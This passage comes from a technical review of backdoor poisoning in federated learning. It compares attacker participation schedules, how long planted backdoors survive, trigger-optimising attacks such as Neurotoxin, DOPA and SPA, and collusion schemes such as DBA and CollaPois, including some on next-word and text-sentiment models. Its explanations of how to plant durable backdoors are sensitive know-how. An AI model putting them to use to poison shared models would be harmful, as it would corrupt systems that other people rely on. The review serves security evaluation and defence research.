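$$T \cdot \frac{K}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{K} = \frac{T}{N}$$

When the server selects clients at random, the attacker's total weight does not depend on K, the number selected per round. With 100 clients and 50 rounds, the total is 0.5 whether the server selects ten clients per round (five appearances at a tenth each) or all 100 (50 appearances at a hundredth each). If the researcher instead places one malicious client in every round, the total is T/K. With ten clients per round, that is 50 appearances at a tenth each, or 5, which is N/K = 10 times as much. In the phone fleet, the ratio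 is 10,000.

Under random sampling, an attacker would need N/K malicious clients, or ten of the 100, to average one malicious update per round. The schedule of one malicious client per round is therefore a poor model of an attacker with one client. It does not closely model an attacker with ten clients either, since random sampling would leave a third of the rounds with no malicious clients and put two or more in a quarter of them.

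*Mingling with the Good* justifies its persistent schedule by assuming that the attacker has compromised enough clients for some to be chosen in every attack round. Its experiments use one malicious client per round, usually with 1,000 clients in total, ten per round and a 300-round attack. Under random selection, these assumptions are inconsistent. The attacker would need 991 of the 1,000 clients to be certain of a place in every round, because only then would there be too few honest clients to fill a round. With 368 clients, the attacker would have a 99% chance of a place in any given round but only about a 5% chance of a place in all 300. Those 368 clients would also supply an average of 3.7 malicious updates per round rather than one.

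Sending one poisoned update per round can still be a simple way to test whether a defence withstands steady poisoning. But a defence that fails this test has faced far more poisoned updates than a single phone could supply.

### Fixed frequency as a stand-in for random sampling

A fixed frequency lets the researcher choose a more modest amount. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* compares it directly with random sampling. For a fair comparison, both schedules have to produce the same average number of malicious updates, which in the notation used here means

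$$f = \frac{N}{MK}$$

The experiments use EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each person as a client and selecting 30 clients per round. The attacker tries to make the model classify about 300 images of 7s, written by 30 chosen people, as 1s. If the attacker controls 3.3% of the clients, or about 112, f is 1 and the fixed schedule has one malicious client in every round. With 0.33%, or about 11 clients, f is 10. The comparison does not include a lone attacker, for whom f would be 113.

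Attacks worked about equally well under the two schedules, with fixed frequency slightly more effective, probably because random sampling spreads the malicious clients unevenly. With 3.3% of clients malicious, random sampling leaves 36% of rounds with no malicious client and puts more than one in 26%. When a round has several, the experiments let them coordinate and divide one boosted update evenly, so the extra clients add little. The paper uses fixed frequency for its remaining tests, partly to give the attacker this advantage and partly because it is easier to see which rounds were attacked. The paper also finds that attacks get weaker once the attacker controls less than 1% of the clients.

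Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, fix the frequency for another reason, which is that results vary less between runs and methods are easier to compare. They plant backdoors in text classifiers trained by 100 clients, with ten selected per round. If one client is malicious, the wait for its next selection follows a geometric distribution with an average of ten rounds, which gives f = 10. A fixed frequency avoids the long gaps and consecutive selections that random selection can produce. Under random selection, the client has about a 12% chance of waiting more than 20 rounds, which gives honest updates time to weaken the backdoor, and a 10% chance of being selected again in the next round.

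The schedule also lets Yoo and Kwak simulate less than one malicious client. They report that 0.1% of clients is enough to poison a simple sentiment classifier. Their experiment has 100 clients, so 0.1% is a tenth of a client, which they simulate by poisoning one round in every hundred. That is the right average for one malicious client among 1,000. But if 1,000 clients shared the same dataset, each client, including the malicious one, would hold a tenth as much data. The result is therefore good evidence about an attacker who rarely takes part, but weaker evidence about a population of 1,000 clients.

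The same attack frequency can imply very different numbers of malicious clients. *Attack of the Tails* tests defences with one attack every ten rounds on several tasks. Under random sampling, that average corresponds to two malicious clients of 200 in the CIFAR-10 task, about 11 of 3,383 in the digit task and about 19 of 1,948 in the tweet sentiment task. A lone attacker would take part, on average, only once every 20, 113 and 195 rounds, respectively.

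The paper also varies how often the attacker takes part, from once every hundred rounds to every round. Separately, it tries sampling clients at random, with 0.5% to 5% of them malicious. A round may then include several malicious clients, but they act independently. Under both schedules, rarer attacks planted the backdoor more slowly, but even very infrequent attacks succeeded if training went on long enough.

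In *Venomancer* (2024), attacking in one round out of ten instead of every round lowered backdoor accuracy by less than six percentage points on each of four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 99.8% to 96.5%. A tenfold error in the assumed attack frequency would therefore hardly change this attack's backdoor accuracy, but the results don't cover the much longer gaps between attacks by a single phone.

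A schedule with random timing can still be unrealistic if the attacker takes part too often. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* points out that a server would rarely select an attacker for many consecutive rounds, and therefore spreads the attacks over randomly chosen rounds, so the attacker doesn't know when its next chance will come. But the paper fixes the number of attacks at 100 of the first 500 rounds for CIFAR-10 and 50 of 500 for Reddit, which it chose so that the baseline attack would have some success. A lone client would average 100 appearances in 500 rounds only if the server selected a fifth of all clients each round.

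### Persistent and random attackers compared

*Mingling with the Good* runs the same attack under both schedules. The persistent attacker has one client in each of the 300 attack rounds. The random attacker controls 1% or 3% of the clients, which attack whenever the server selects them. The paper reports around 30 rounds with malicious clients at 1% and around 100 at 3%. The formula gives about 29 and 79. The second figure is lower than the 90 expected selections because some of them fall in the same round.

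The highest backdoor accuracy during each experiment was:

| Backdoor | Persistent: 300 poisoned rounds | Random, 1%: about 29 | Random, 3%: about 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: dogs labelled as trucks | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10: Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10: dogs labelled as cats, with no dogs in honest data | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.7% |
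| Digits: 7s from old Swedish records labelled as 1s | 96.0% | 83.0% | 100.0% |

In four further tests, on other image datasets and Reddit, all three attackers reached the same peak backdoor accuracy. So the random attacker with 3% of clients did at least as well as the persistent one in every test, with about a quarter as many poisoned rounds. The additional rounds may still help, because peak accuracy doesn't show how quickly the backdoor appeared, and more poison cannot raise it once it is close to 100%. The random attacker with 1% of clients did clearly worse only on the digits, but its backdoors also tended to fade more after the attack.

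Even 1% of 1,000 clients is ten clients. The paper's closest test to a lone attacker uses one malicious client out of the 1,000 and extends the attack to 1,000 rounds. Backdoor accuracy rose a little whenever that client took part and fell between those rounds. By the end of the attack, it was between 79% and 97% for the three CIFAR-10 backdoors. The client took part about 15 times, compared with an expected ten. The chance of 15 or more is about 8%, so this attacker was somewhat lucky and sent about 50% more poisoned updates than expected.

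### Two calculations against fixed participation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that schedules guaranteeing the attacker's participation greatly exaggerate what an attacker can do, because real servers select clients at random. They support this with two calculations, both for a server that selects 10% of clients per round.

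For the first, they calculate how many of 100 clients an attacker must compromise to have a 99% chance that at least four of the ten selected are malicious. Their answer, 71, is correct if the ten selections are independent draws, each with a 71% chance of being malicious. But a server doesn't select the same client twice in one round, so 69 malicious clients are enough, with a probability of 99.1%. With 68, the probability is 98.9%.

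The correction is small, and four malicious clients in nearly every round remains an extravagant assumption. The objection is weaker for schedules with one malicious client per round. An attacker needs to control 36 of the 100 clients for a 99% chance that at least one is among the ten selected. That is still far more than the 1% to 10% that Chen and colleagues consider practical.

The second calculation gives an attack that lasts five rounds a probability of 0.1 to the power of 5, or 0.00001, which the paper calls "almost impossible". This is the correct probability that one particular client is selected in five specific consecutive rounds. If the five consecutive rounds can fall anywhere in a 50-round window, the probability rises to about 0.0004, which is still tiny.

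However, the figure does not apply to an attacker who controls several clients, because only one of them has to be selected in each round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues call practical, the probability that five given consecutive rounds each include at least one of them is about 13%. A lone attacker may not need consecutive rounds either, and is selected five times in 50 rounds on average. The calculation is a good argument against experiments in which one client attacks in consecutive rounds, but it doesn't rule out one client sending five poisoned updates.

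### When every client takes part

In a cross-silo system, such as a group of hospitals, every client usually takes part in every round (K = N), so the hypergeometric formula gives exactly M malicious clients per round. A lone malicious hospital therefore takes part in every round, a schedule that would be very generous to an attacker with a single phone. "At most one malicious client per round" means the same as M = 1 in this setting, because two malicious hospitals would both take part in every round.

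The attacker also gains control over timing. A malicious hospital can wait until the shared model has nearly converged and then attack once (a single-shot attack), attack every tenth round (a fixed-frequency attack), or alternate between honest and malicious training (an on-off attack).

When every client takes part in every round, the attacker has less weight in each one. In one experiment in *Attack of the Tails*, all 90 clients take part and one attacker poisons its data for 50 consecutive rounds. With equal weights, the attacker's total weight over those rounds would be 50/90, about 0.56, close to the expected total of 0.5 for the rarely selected attacker of Qin and colleagues. If one of ten hospitals in a consortium were the attacker, its total over 50 rounds would be 5, the same as for a simulated phone that appears in every round alongside nine others.

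*Mingling with the Good* also tests a cross-silo system with 20 clients that hold 1,024 images each. Two types of backdoor reached an accuracy above 90%. But four of the 20 clients attacked in each of the 300 attack rounds, which gave the attacker a fifth of the total weight, while a single malicious client would have a twentieth.

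## Can a lone attacker with few chances plant a backdoor that lasts?

After a poisoned update enters the shared model, honest clients keep training the model on clean data, which usually weakens the backdoor. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round can keep reinforcing the backdoor, but a malicious phone may wait hundreds of rounds for its next chance, so its backdoor has to last without reinforcement.

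### Why backdoors fade

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why backdoors fade, using the example of a backdoor that consists of a single changed weight. The attacker raises the weight, and the backdoor works while it stays high. If ordinary predictions also depend on that weight, an honest update may push it back down, and this can happen in any later round. In one of the paper's tests, on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% by 11 rounds after the attack ended and reached zero after 24.

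The server learning rate affects how quickly this happens. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate makes a backdoor take hold faster and fade faster once the attack stops, because each update, poisoned or clean, moves the model further. With a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to plant and lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how much its trigger overlaps with honest data. In the Reddit task, ordinary backdoors triggered by common phrases disappeared almost immediately, while a backdoor triggered by phrases such as "Roads in Athens" lasted longer because few honest users write about roads in Athens. A backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern can still fade, even though the pattern appears in no honest data. Dao and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a link between the pattern and the target label,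 and that training on normal images with correct labels gradually erases this link.

The third influence is how far training has progressed, because the large honest updates of the first rounds soon erase a backdoor. Many later experiments favour the attacker by starting the attack only after the shared model has converged.

Zhang and colleagues measure durability as lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which the success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%. Lifespan therefore also depends on the backdoor's initial strength. Dao and colleagues tested a backdoor on rare images with 10% of clients malicious and no defence. Its lifespan was 198 rounds on handwritten characters but zero on CIFAR-10, where its success rate never exceeded 50.5%, so even slight fading took it below the threshold.

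A simple model shows why fading matters most to an attacker who rarely takes part. Suppose each poisoned update adds a strength a to the backdoor, and a share r of the existing strength survives each round. If the attacker takes part every f rounds, the strength just after each appearance settles at

$$b = a + a r^{f} + a r^{2f} + \dots = \frac{a}{1 - r^{f}}$$

| Rounds between appearances, f | r = 0.95 (strength halves in about 14 rounds) | r = 0.99 (halves in about 69 rounds) |
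|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20a | 100a |
| 10 | 2.5a | 10.5a |
| 100 | 1.0a | 1.6a |

An attacker present in every round can build a strong backdoor from weak updates even if it fades quickly, but an attacker who appears every 100 rounds starts almost from nothing each time. Real backdoors do not fade this regularly, and the success rate does not rise in proportion to strength, but the formula still explains what researchers have tried. If the attacker cannot appear more often, and a limit on update length prevents a large *a*, they can slow the fading or choose a trigger that needs little strength to work.

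### Weights that honest clients leave alone

Neurotoxin slows the fading by training the backdoor into weights that honest clients are less likely to overwrite. Most of the size of a combined honest update usually lies in a small share of the weights, so the attacker avoids those and uses the others. The attack by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same idea. If the attacker avoids too many weights, the remaining ones cannot hold the backdoor well.

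The gain was largest for the hardest triggers. In one set of Reddit tests, the attacker sent poisoned updates in 80 rounds to make the model complete phrases about race with insults. Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 123 with a three-word trigger, and from 32 to 122 with a single common word. The server limited the length of updates in all of these tests. When it also added a little random noise in another test, the lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41 for Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 for the ordinary attack. Noise reaches every weight, including those that honest clients rarely change, so it weakens Neurotoxin more.

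An attacker with a single device could not expect to carry out the paper's attacks on the Reddit task, even though only one compromised device takes part in each attack round. The task has 8,000 devices, with ten selected per round for at most 2,200 rounds, so a single device would take part fewer than three times on average. The smallest attack in the paper has 40 poisoned rounds, because the ordinary attack needed that many to reach 100% success on every trigger. An attacker would need about 15 devices to average 40 appearances during training. If the 40 rounds are consecutive, as Qin and colleagues describe them, the attacker would need about 800 devices to average one per round.

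Rare participation can also make Neurotoxin harder to use. The attack finds the busy weights from the previous round's combined update, which a client absent from that round may not have. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* tested a version that estimates the busy weights from the attacker's own clean data instead. The backdoor still outlasted an ordinary one, but it took hold slowly, which is a serious drawback for an attacker with few chances.

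### Anticipating later honest updates

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* proposes an attack in which the attacker simulates several rounds of federated averaging after the poisoned update, using samples of their own data in place of other clients' data. They then choose the update that keeps the backdoor working throughout the simulated rounds, rather than only in the next shared model. The simulation does not have to be very accurate. On CIFAR-10, 100 images were enough for a notably successful attack, although more images helped and random noise in place of images did not work.

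In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the server selects ten of 100 clients in each of 2,000 rounds and so receives 20,000 updates. The attacker sends 100 of them, in rounds chosen at random from the first 500. At the end of training, 1,500 rounds after the attack period, backdoor accuracy is about 60%, compared with 20% for the baseline, an ordinary backdoor attack that scales its update up to the server's limit.

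Those two figures come from a plotted example. The paper also reports averages over five runs, which cover all the rounds after the last attack:

| Task | Baseline | Anticipating later updates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, evenly divided data | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, next word | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Tweets, positive or negative | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The lead on this measure is therefore about 26 percentage points on uneven CIFAR-10 data but only three on the tweets. When the attacker took part in consecutive rounds instead, the lead on uneven CIFAR-10 data was about four points. This supports the paper's main claim that anticipation helps most when there are gaps between attacks.

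But 100 attacks are still twice the 50 that a single client would average. The gap is much larger on the text tasks, where the attacker appears roughly 20 times as often as a lone client would. On Reddit, with 2,000 users, a lone client would average 2.5 appearances instead of 50, and on the tweets, with 1,000 users, it would average five instead of 100.

In another respect the test is demanding, because the backdoor had to survive while the shared model was still learning its main task. The attack window covers the first quarter of training, and the paper mentions no pretrained model. However, 100 poisoned rounds were no longer enough with more than 20 clients per round, and more uneven data weakened the attack. It is designed to work against servers that limit the length of updates, and Krum and the coordinate-wise median both largely stopped it.

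### Triggers that need little planting

DOPA, an attack by Qin and colleagues, focuses mainly on the trigger. The attacker makes several copies of the shared model and trains each on a different part of their own data, at a different learning rate, to simulate the different directions in which real clients might move the model. The attacker then searches for a small patch of pixels that pushes all the copies towards the target label, adds it to some local images, and trains on these poisoned images. A patch that works on many versions of the model should keep working as the shared model changes.

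The threat model is the strict one described earlier, in which a single client can expect about five appearances in a 50-round window. Qin and colleagues claim success rates of 70–100% in most settings. They measure success as the average over the ten rounds after the window closes:

| Test | No defence | Defences with success above 70% | Lowest success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven data | 100% | 10 of 12 | Krum 43%, FLTrust 46% |
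| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 100% | 10 of 12 | FLTrust 38%, Krum 47% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network (VGG16) | 100% | 12 of 12 | Krum 99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set | 78% | 7 of 12 | Krum 1%, FLAME 2%, median 20% |

FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from trusted data, and FLAME clusters updates, limits their length and adds noise. The claim holds for CIFAR-10 but only just for Tiny-ImageNet. In CIFAR-10 tests of 2,000 rounds, the backdoor's success rate stayed close to 100% throughout under several defences, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each weight.

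Some of this success does not depend on a backdoor in the model, because the trigger is partly an adversarial pattern, an input change that fools a clean model. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected every malicious update during the window, and the trigger still worked on 40–50% of images. Qin and colleagues therefore tried a DOPA trigger on a separate CIFAR-10 model that no attacker had touched, and it succeeded 50.38% of the time. When the trigger works this way, honest training has no planted weights to overwrite.

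The Krum results on CIFAR-10 with the default network are therefore not evidence of a planted backdoor. Success rates close to 100% do suggest that the poisoned updates contributed, but the baseline should be about 50%, not zero. The Tiny-ImageNet results are clearer evidence because the trigger had almost no effect there under Krum. The 78% success rate without a defence is therefore probably due much more to the poisoned updates.

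*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the attacker to one client and few rounds. Most backdoor attacks train the model to give the target label whenever an image contains the trigger. SPA instead trains the model to give images with the trigger internal representations similar to those of real images of the target class. If the target is "ship", the later layers of the network should receive similar features from an image with the trigger and an ordinary image of a ship. This is meant to make the malicious update less unusual and leave less for honest clients' training to correct. SPA also optimises the trigger against the latest shared model.

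The experiments have 100 clients, with ten selected per round, and the attack window runs from round 2,000 to round 2,100. One client would be selected ten times on average in that window. Success rates exceeded 98% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, with no defence and under each of six defences. Training also stops at round 2,100, so the results don't show whether the backdoor lasts after the attack ends.

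The main durability test runs to round 3,000, and the success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the window, which is nearly all of the remaining rounds. But Zhu and colleagues used three malicious clients in this test to strengthen the backdoors. They report that the backdoor also persisted in a separate experiment with one malicious client, which compares random participation with ten consecutive rounds at the start or end of the window. Random participation is the relevant case here because the server would almost never select a lone client ten times in a row.

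Trigger optimisation accounts for much of SPA's success. On CIFAR-10, its success rate with a pixel pattern was 54% when the pattern was fixed and 98% when it was optimised. With a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the rate rose from 68% to nearly 100% with optimisation. Ordinary data poisoning by one client reached 67% in the same setting. Making trigger images resemble the target class therefore did little on its own to raise the success rate, although it may still have helped the update avoid detection.

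Zhu and colleagues describe the optimised trigger as exploiting a "natural backdoor", a weakness already present in the shared model. As with DOPA, the trigger might therefore work on a model that was never attacked, but none of their tables gives its success rate on one. This rate matters most for defences such as Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning had a success rate of 0.4%, while SPA's was nearly 100%. SPA's updates may have passed the filter, or the trigger may have worked largely without them.

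### Repeated runs and outside tests

The three attacks designed for scarce participation differ in how much evidence stands behind them:

| CIFAR-10 test | Appearances in the window | Average for one client | State of the model when the attack begins | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* | 100, fixed in advance | 50 | Early in training, no pretraining mentioned | Five |
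| Qin and colleagues (DOPA) | "Fewer than ten" | 5 | Clean pretrained model | One fixed seed |
| Zhu and colleagues (SPA) | "Approximately 10" | 10 | After 2,000 rounds of training | None reported |

Qin and colleagues use the same random seed, 20, for every attack. If the seed also determines which clients the server selects, the malicious client appeared in the same rounds under every method. That makes the comparison fair, but every result then depends on one draw. The phrase "fewer than ten" barely narrows the number of appearances, because about 98% of random 50-round windows would give fewer than ten. SPA's "approximately 10" appears to be the expected number over 100 rounds, and the actual number would be between six and 14 in about 87% of such windows. Neither paper shows how much the success rate varies between draws, and it could vary widely for an attacker with five or ten chances.

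The durability claims for anticipation, DOPA and SPA rest on tests by the researchers who proposed them. Other groups have re-tested Neurotoxin, with conflicting results. With one malicious client, CIFAR-10 and no defence, Qin and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.8% for Neurotoxin, while Zhu and colleagues measured 64%. Both simulate 100 clients with ten per round, and use the same kind of network and a mildly uneven data split. Zhu and colleagues allow twice as many rounds, which probably explains part of the gap. Qin and colleagues also attribute their low figure to the short window. They obtained much higher success rates with a 100-round window, but in that test they also raised the number of malicious clients to ten.

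In both groups' tests, a single client using A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger, reached about 99%. But Dao and colleagues found an error in the official A3FL code that gives poisoned images pixel values no real image can have, and correcting it weakened the attack significantly. Zhu and colleagues say they followed the original implementations, so their A3FL figure may reflect the error.

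Dao and colleagues also criticise the original Neurotoxin evaluation for using the same data to train and test the backdoor, which can make a backdoor look more general than it is. In their tests, Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the malicious clients shared a dataset. Clients with different data chose different weights to avoid, so their combined updates spread into weights that honest clients change. A lone attacker has only one dataset and so avoids this problem.

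## What does "no collusion" rule out?

A "no collusion" assumption means that malicious clients do not share triggers, data or updates. Sharing these would let them do things that a lone client cannot. The assumption does not limit how many malicious clients there are or how many people control them.

### Four arrangements of malicious clients

If collusion means any coordination between malicious clients, whoever controls them, the assumption has these effects:

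| Arrangement | Example | Does "no collusion" exclude it? | Does "at most one malicious client per round" exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One malicious client | One dishonest hospital | No | No |
| Sybils: one attacker's clients all send the same poison | One person with twenty accounts | Yes | Only when two take part in the same round |
| Divided work | Four clients that each plant part of a trigger | Yes | Only when two take part in the same round |
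| Independent attackers with different goals | Rival companies that each promote their own products | No | Only when two take part in the same round |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that millions of participants are all honest, so independent attackers are a realistic possibility in large systems.

"No collusion" has no settled meaning. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) assumes "no collusion between the server and the attacker", yet all its malicious clients work from one shared poisoned model. A person with twenty accounts arguably has nobody to collude with, so unless a paper defines the phrase, readers can't tell whether it allows such sybils.

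A definition of "no collusion" also has to cover planning before training. Lian and colleagues distinguish attacks whose clients agree on a plan in advance from attacks whose clients exchange information in every round. The second kind needs a private channel and clients that take part at the same time. If "no collusion" forbids only communication during training, it still permits attacks planned beforehand, including the best-known attack that splits a trigger among clients.

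### Many clients, one poisoned model

Sybils give an attacker more weight. For model replacement under plain averaging with K clients per round, a lone malicious client must scale its update by K, but m sybils in the same round only need to scale theirs by K/m each. With ten clients per round, four sybils can each use a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. Their updates are shorter and so less conspicuous, but they resemble each other, and some defences look for that similarity.

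CollaPois, the attack by Lai and colleagues, uses this approach over many rounds. The attacker pools the data of all the compromised clients, trains one backdoored model X, and gives every compromised client a copy. Whenever the server selects a compromised client, that client sends the difference between X and the current shared model, multiplied by a random factor slightly below one so that the updates are not identical. Each update pulls the shared model towards X.

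Honest clients with varied data pull in many different directions, so their updates partly cancel out. Lai and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker needs fewer colluding clients when honest data are more diverse. They derive a minimum number C out of N clients:

$$\frac{C}{N} \geq \frac{2-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{a+b+2-\mu^2-\sigma^2}$$

Here a and b are the limits of the random factor, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle, in radians, between an honest update and the combined malicious update. The bound describes a worst case in which the honest updates together directly oppose the attack, so the formula treats an angle of zero as full opposition. Success means only that the shared model moves closer to X in one round.

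With random factors between 0.9 and 1, the minimum is 51% of clients when all the angles are zero. It falls to 34% when μ² + σ² is 1, and to 5% when the sum is 1.9.

The formula's low values may be too low, because it matches a calculation that replaces the cosine of each angle β with 1 − β²/2, which is accurate only for small angles. If every angle is 81 degrees, the formula gives a minimum close to zero, but the exact cosine gives about 14%. More diverse data still reduce the number of clients needed, but by less than the formula predicts.

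The measured effect of data diversity was small. With 1% of clients compromised, CollaPois had an average success rate of 83.3% on extremely uneven data (α = 0.01) and 79.9% on nearly uniform data (α = 100). These runs keep the number of malicious clients fixed, so they don't show how many clients the attacker needs.

The colluding clients rarely took part in the same round in these experiments. The text task has 5,600 clients and the handwriting task 3,400, and the server selects each client with 1% probability in each round. With 1% of clients compromised, two or more malicious clients would take part in only about 11% of rounds in the text task and 5% in the handwriting task. Limiting each round to one malicious client would therefore barely hinder this attack. Its clients cooperate through a model that the attacker prepared before they took part.

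### A trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which many defence papers now use as a test. For images, the full trigger is four short bars near the top-left corner. Each of four malicious clients adds only one of the bars to some of its training images, changes the labels of those images to the attacker's target, and trains on the rest as usual.

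Each client's model therefore learns to connect its own bar with the target label without seeing the other three. After the server averages the updates, the attacker uses all four bars together on the shared model. Xie and colleagues report that the complete trigger worked better than any single bar, even though no client had trained on it. In one example, the shared model classified a handwritten 4 correctly with any one bar added, but classified it as a 2 with all four.

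The experiments compared a trigger split among several malicious clients with a complete trigger used by a single attacker. When all the malicious clients took part in every round, the split trigger had the higher success rate on all four datasets. In a second set of tests, each malicious client sent only one scaled-up update. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the four clients sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still worked on 89% of images and the single attacker's on 21%.

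Xie and colleagues made this comparison fairer by matching the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned data to within 4%. But the distributed attack still sent four poisoned updates, while the single attacker sent only one.

The scaled version also satisfies a limit of one malicious client per round, although it depends on collusion. The limit does not weaken the attack, which did poorly when all four clients sent their scaled updates in the same round. With a scaling factor of 100, a server learning rate of 0.1 and ten clients per round, one update was already enough for full model replacement (100 × 0.1 / 10 = 1), and four at once overshoot.

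### Splitting the trigger or adding clients?

Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same clients all using the complete trigger. They ran this comparison themselves, with three main groups:

- one malicious client with the complete trigger
- four malicious clients, each with the complete trigger
- four malicious clients, each with one piece.

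The difference between the first two groups is the effect of adding clients. The two groups of four send the same number of poisoned updates with the same weight, so the difference between them is the effect of splitting the trigger.

In the main experiments, the server selected ten of 100 clients at random for 200 attack rounds, and 100 clean rounds followed. One malicious client would average 20 appearances during the attack, and four would average 80 between them. The table shows how the attack success rate changed, in percentage points, as measured after the clean rounds and averaged over five runs:

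| Dataset and network | Four clients instead of one | Splitting the trigger among the four |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +36.0 | −9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | +37.1 | −16.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | +33.8 | +2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | +60.3 | −54.0 |
| MNIST, simple network | +15.9 | +2.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | +48.9 | −38.3 |

The extra clients helped in every case. Splitting the trigger helped only slightly on the simple networks and did harm elsewhere. The two very large losses on convolutional networks arose mostly because Lian and colleagues had tuned the length of malicious training for the complete trigger. When they gave each version its best setting, splitting the trigger added 4.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and 8.7 on MNIST.

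They also recreated the scaled attack of Xie and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with malicious updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 clean rounds, the success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher with four clients that each used one piece of the trigger than with one client that attacked once, which reproduces the original advantage. But with four clients that each used the complete trigger, it was 22.8 points higher than with the single client.

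In the most informative test for a lone attacker, one client sent the poisoned updates in all four turns. It scored within 6.1 points of four clients using the complete trigger and, by the reported averages, about seven points higher than the split trigger. So most of the distributed attack's advantage comes from sending four poisoned updates, which one client can do if the server selects it often enough.

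Several malicious clients are much more likely than one to cover a given set of rounds. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random each round, a lone malicious client has a 0.01% chance of taking part in all of four given rounds, while a group of four has about a 1.5% chance of having at least one member in each.

These results apply to small patches stamped on images, and each configuration has only five runs. Lian and colleagues also added the recreated attack after seeing their main results. But two findings from other papers are consistent with these results. As described earlier, Dao and colleagues found the split trigger weaker than the ordinary one under random sampling. Xie and colleagues' attack succeeded against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients with similar updates. They explain that the four clients' combined weight could still exceed the single attacker's.

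### What splitting changes

Splitting the trigger changes what the shared model learns. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate when clients had trained on separate pieces, compared with 19% when they had trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on separate pieces, one piece alone worked on at least 80% of images, and none of the models needed all four pieces.

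In the example of the handwritten 4, by contrast, no single bar had any effect. That example shows one image, while the later result covers 60 models, so the later result is better evidence about what these attacks usually plant. A defence test that uses only the complete trigger could miss a piece that still works by itself.

The effect of splitting the trigger also depends on where the pieces are placed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Lian and colleagues found that splitting it lowered the success rate after 100 clean rounds by 9.6 points in the compact arrangement, but raised it by 16.6 points when the pieces were in the four corners of the image. Xie and colleagues, however, had reported low success rates for corner pieces on their image datasets. They used scaled updates in chosen rounds, while Lian and colleagues used unscaled updates and random selection, which may explain the disagreement.

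### Coordination that a lone client cannot copy

Later attacks coordinate clients in other ways, and Lian and colleagues group them by the problem each tries to solve. One problem is that a piece of the trigger never reaches the shared model if the server doesn't select the client that holds it. The SSRDBA attack gives clients overlapping pieces so that the selected clients can still cover the whole trigger.

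In a test of this idea, each of four clients held two neighbouring pieces, so any three clients covered the trigger. After 100 clean rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 10 to 14 points higher than that of a backdoor planted with separate pieces. It lasted about as long as a backdoor planted with the complete trigger, while using half as many trigger pixels.

FCBA, another successor, uses 14 malicious clients, one for each combination of one, two or three of the four trigger pieces. Its original study reports a success rate of 79.5% on CIFAR-10 after 120 clean rounds. Lian and colleagues tested a similar arrangement and found that, after 100 clean rounds, the combinations added 9.1 points compared with 14 clients that all used the complete trigger. Using 14 clients instead of one had added 58.2 points. A defence that stops one client but fails against FCBA may therefore be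 failing because of the number of clients rather than the way the trigger is divided among them.

A lone client cannot reproduce some forms of coordination, however many turns it gets. In one attack on internet-connected devices, malicious clients adjust their updates so that each becomes shorter but their sum stays the same. For example, if one update raises a weight and another lowers it by the same amount, the attacker can remove both changes. The shorter updates are harder to detect for a server that checks the length of each one.

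This works only if the clients take part in the same round and know enough about each other's updates. Both "no collusion" and "at most one malicious client per round" exclude it. By contrast, CollaPois and the scaled distributed attack keep most of their advantage under the per-round limit.

### Attackers who get in each other's way

Independent attackers don't share a plan, and their backdoors may compete. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests up to eight attackers, each with their own trigger and target label. Its motivating example is a group of competing companies that train a recommendation model together, one of which plants a backdoor to promote its own products.

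The simulation has 100 clients, with ten selected per round. In the main test, the attackers take part in every round and don't scale their updates, so eight attackers would supply eight of the ten updates each time. The threat model also gives the attacker "full access to the server", but the only changes described in the experiments are to the clients' data, training and updates.

The average success rates of the eight triggers were:

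| Dataset | Each attacker alone | All eight attackers together |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% |

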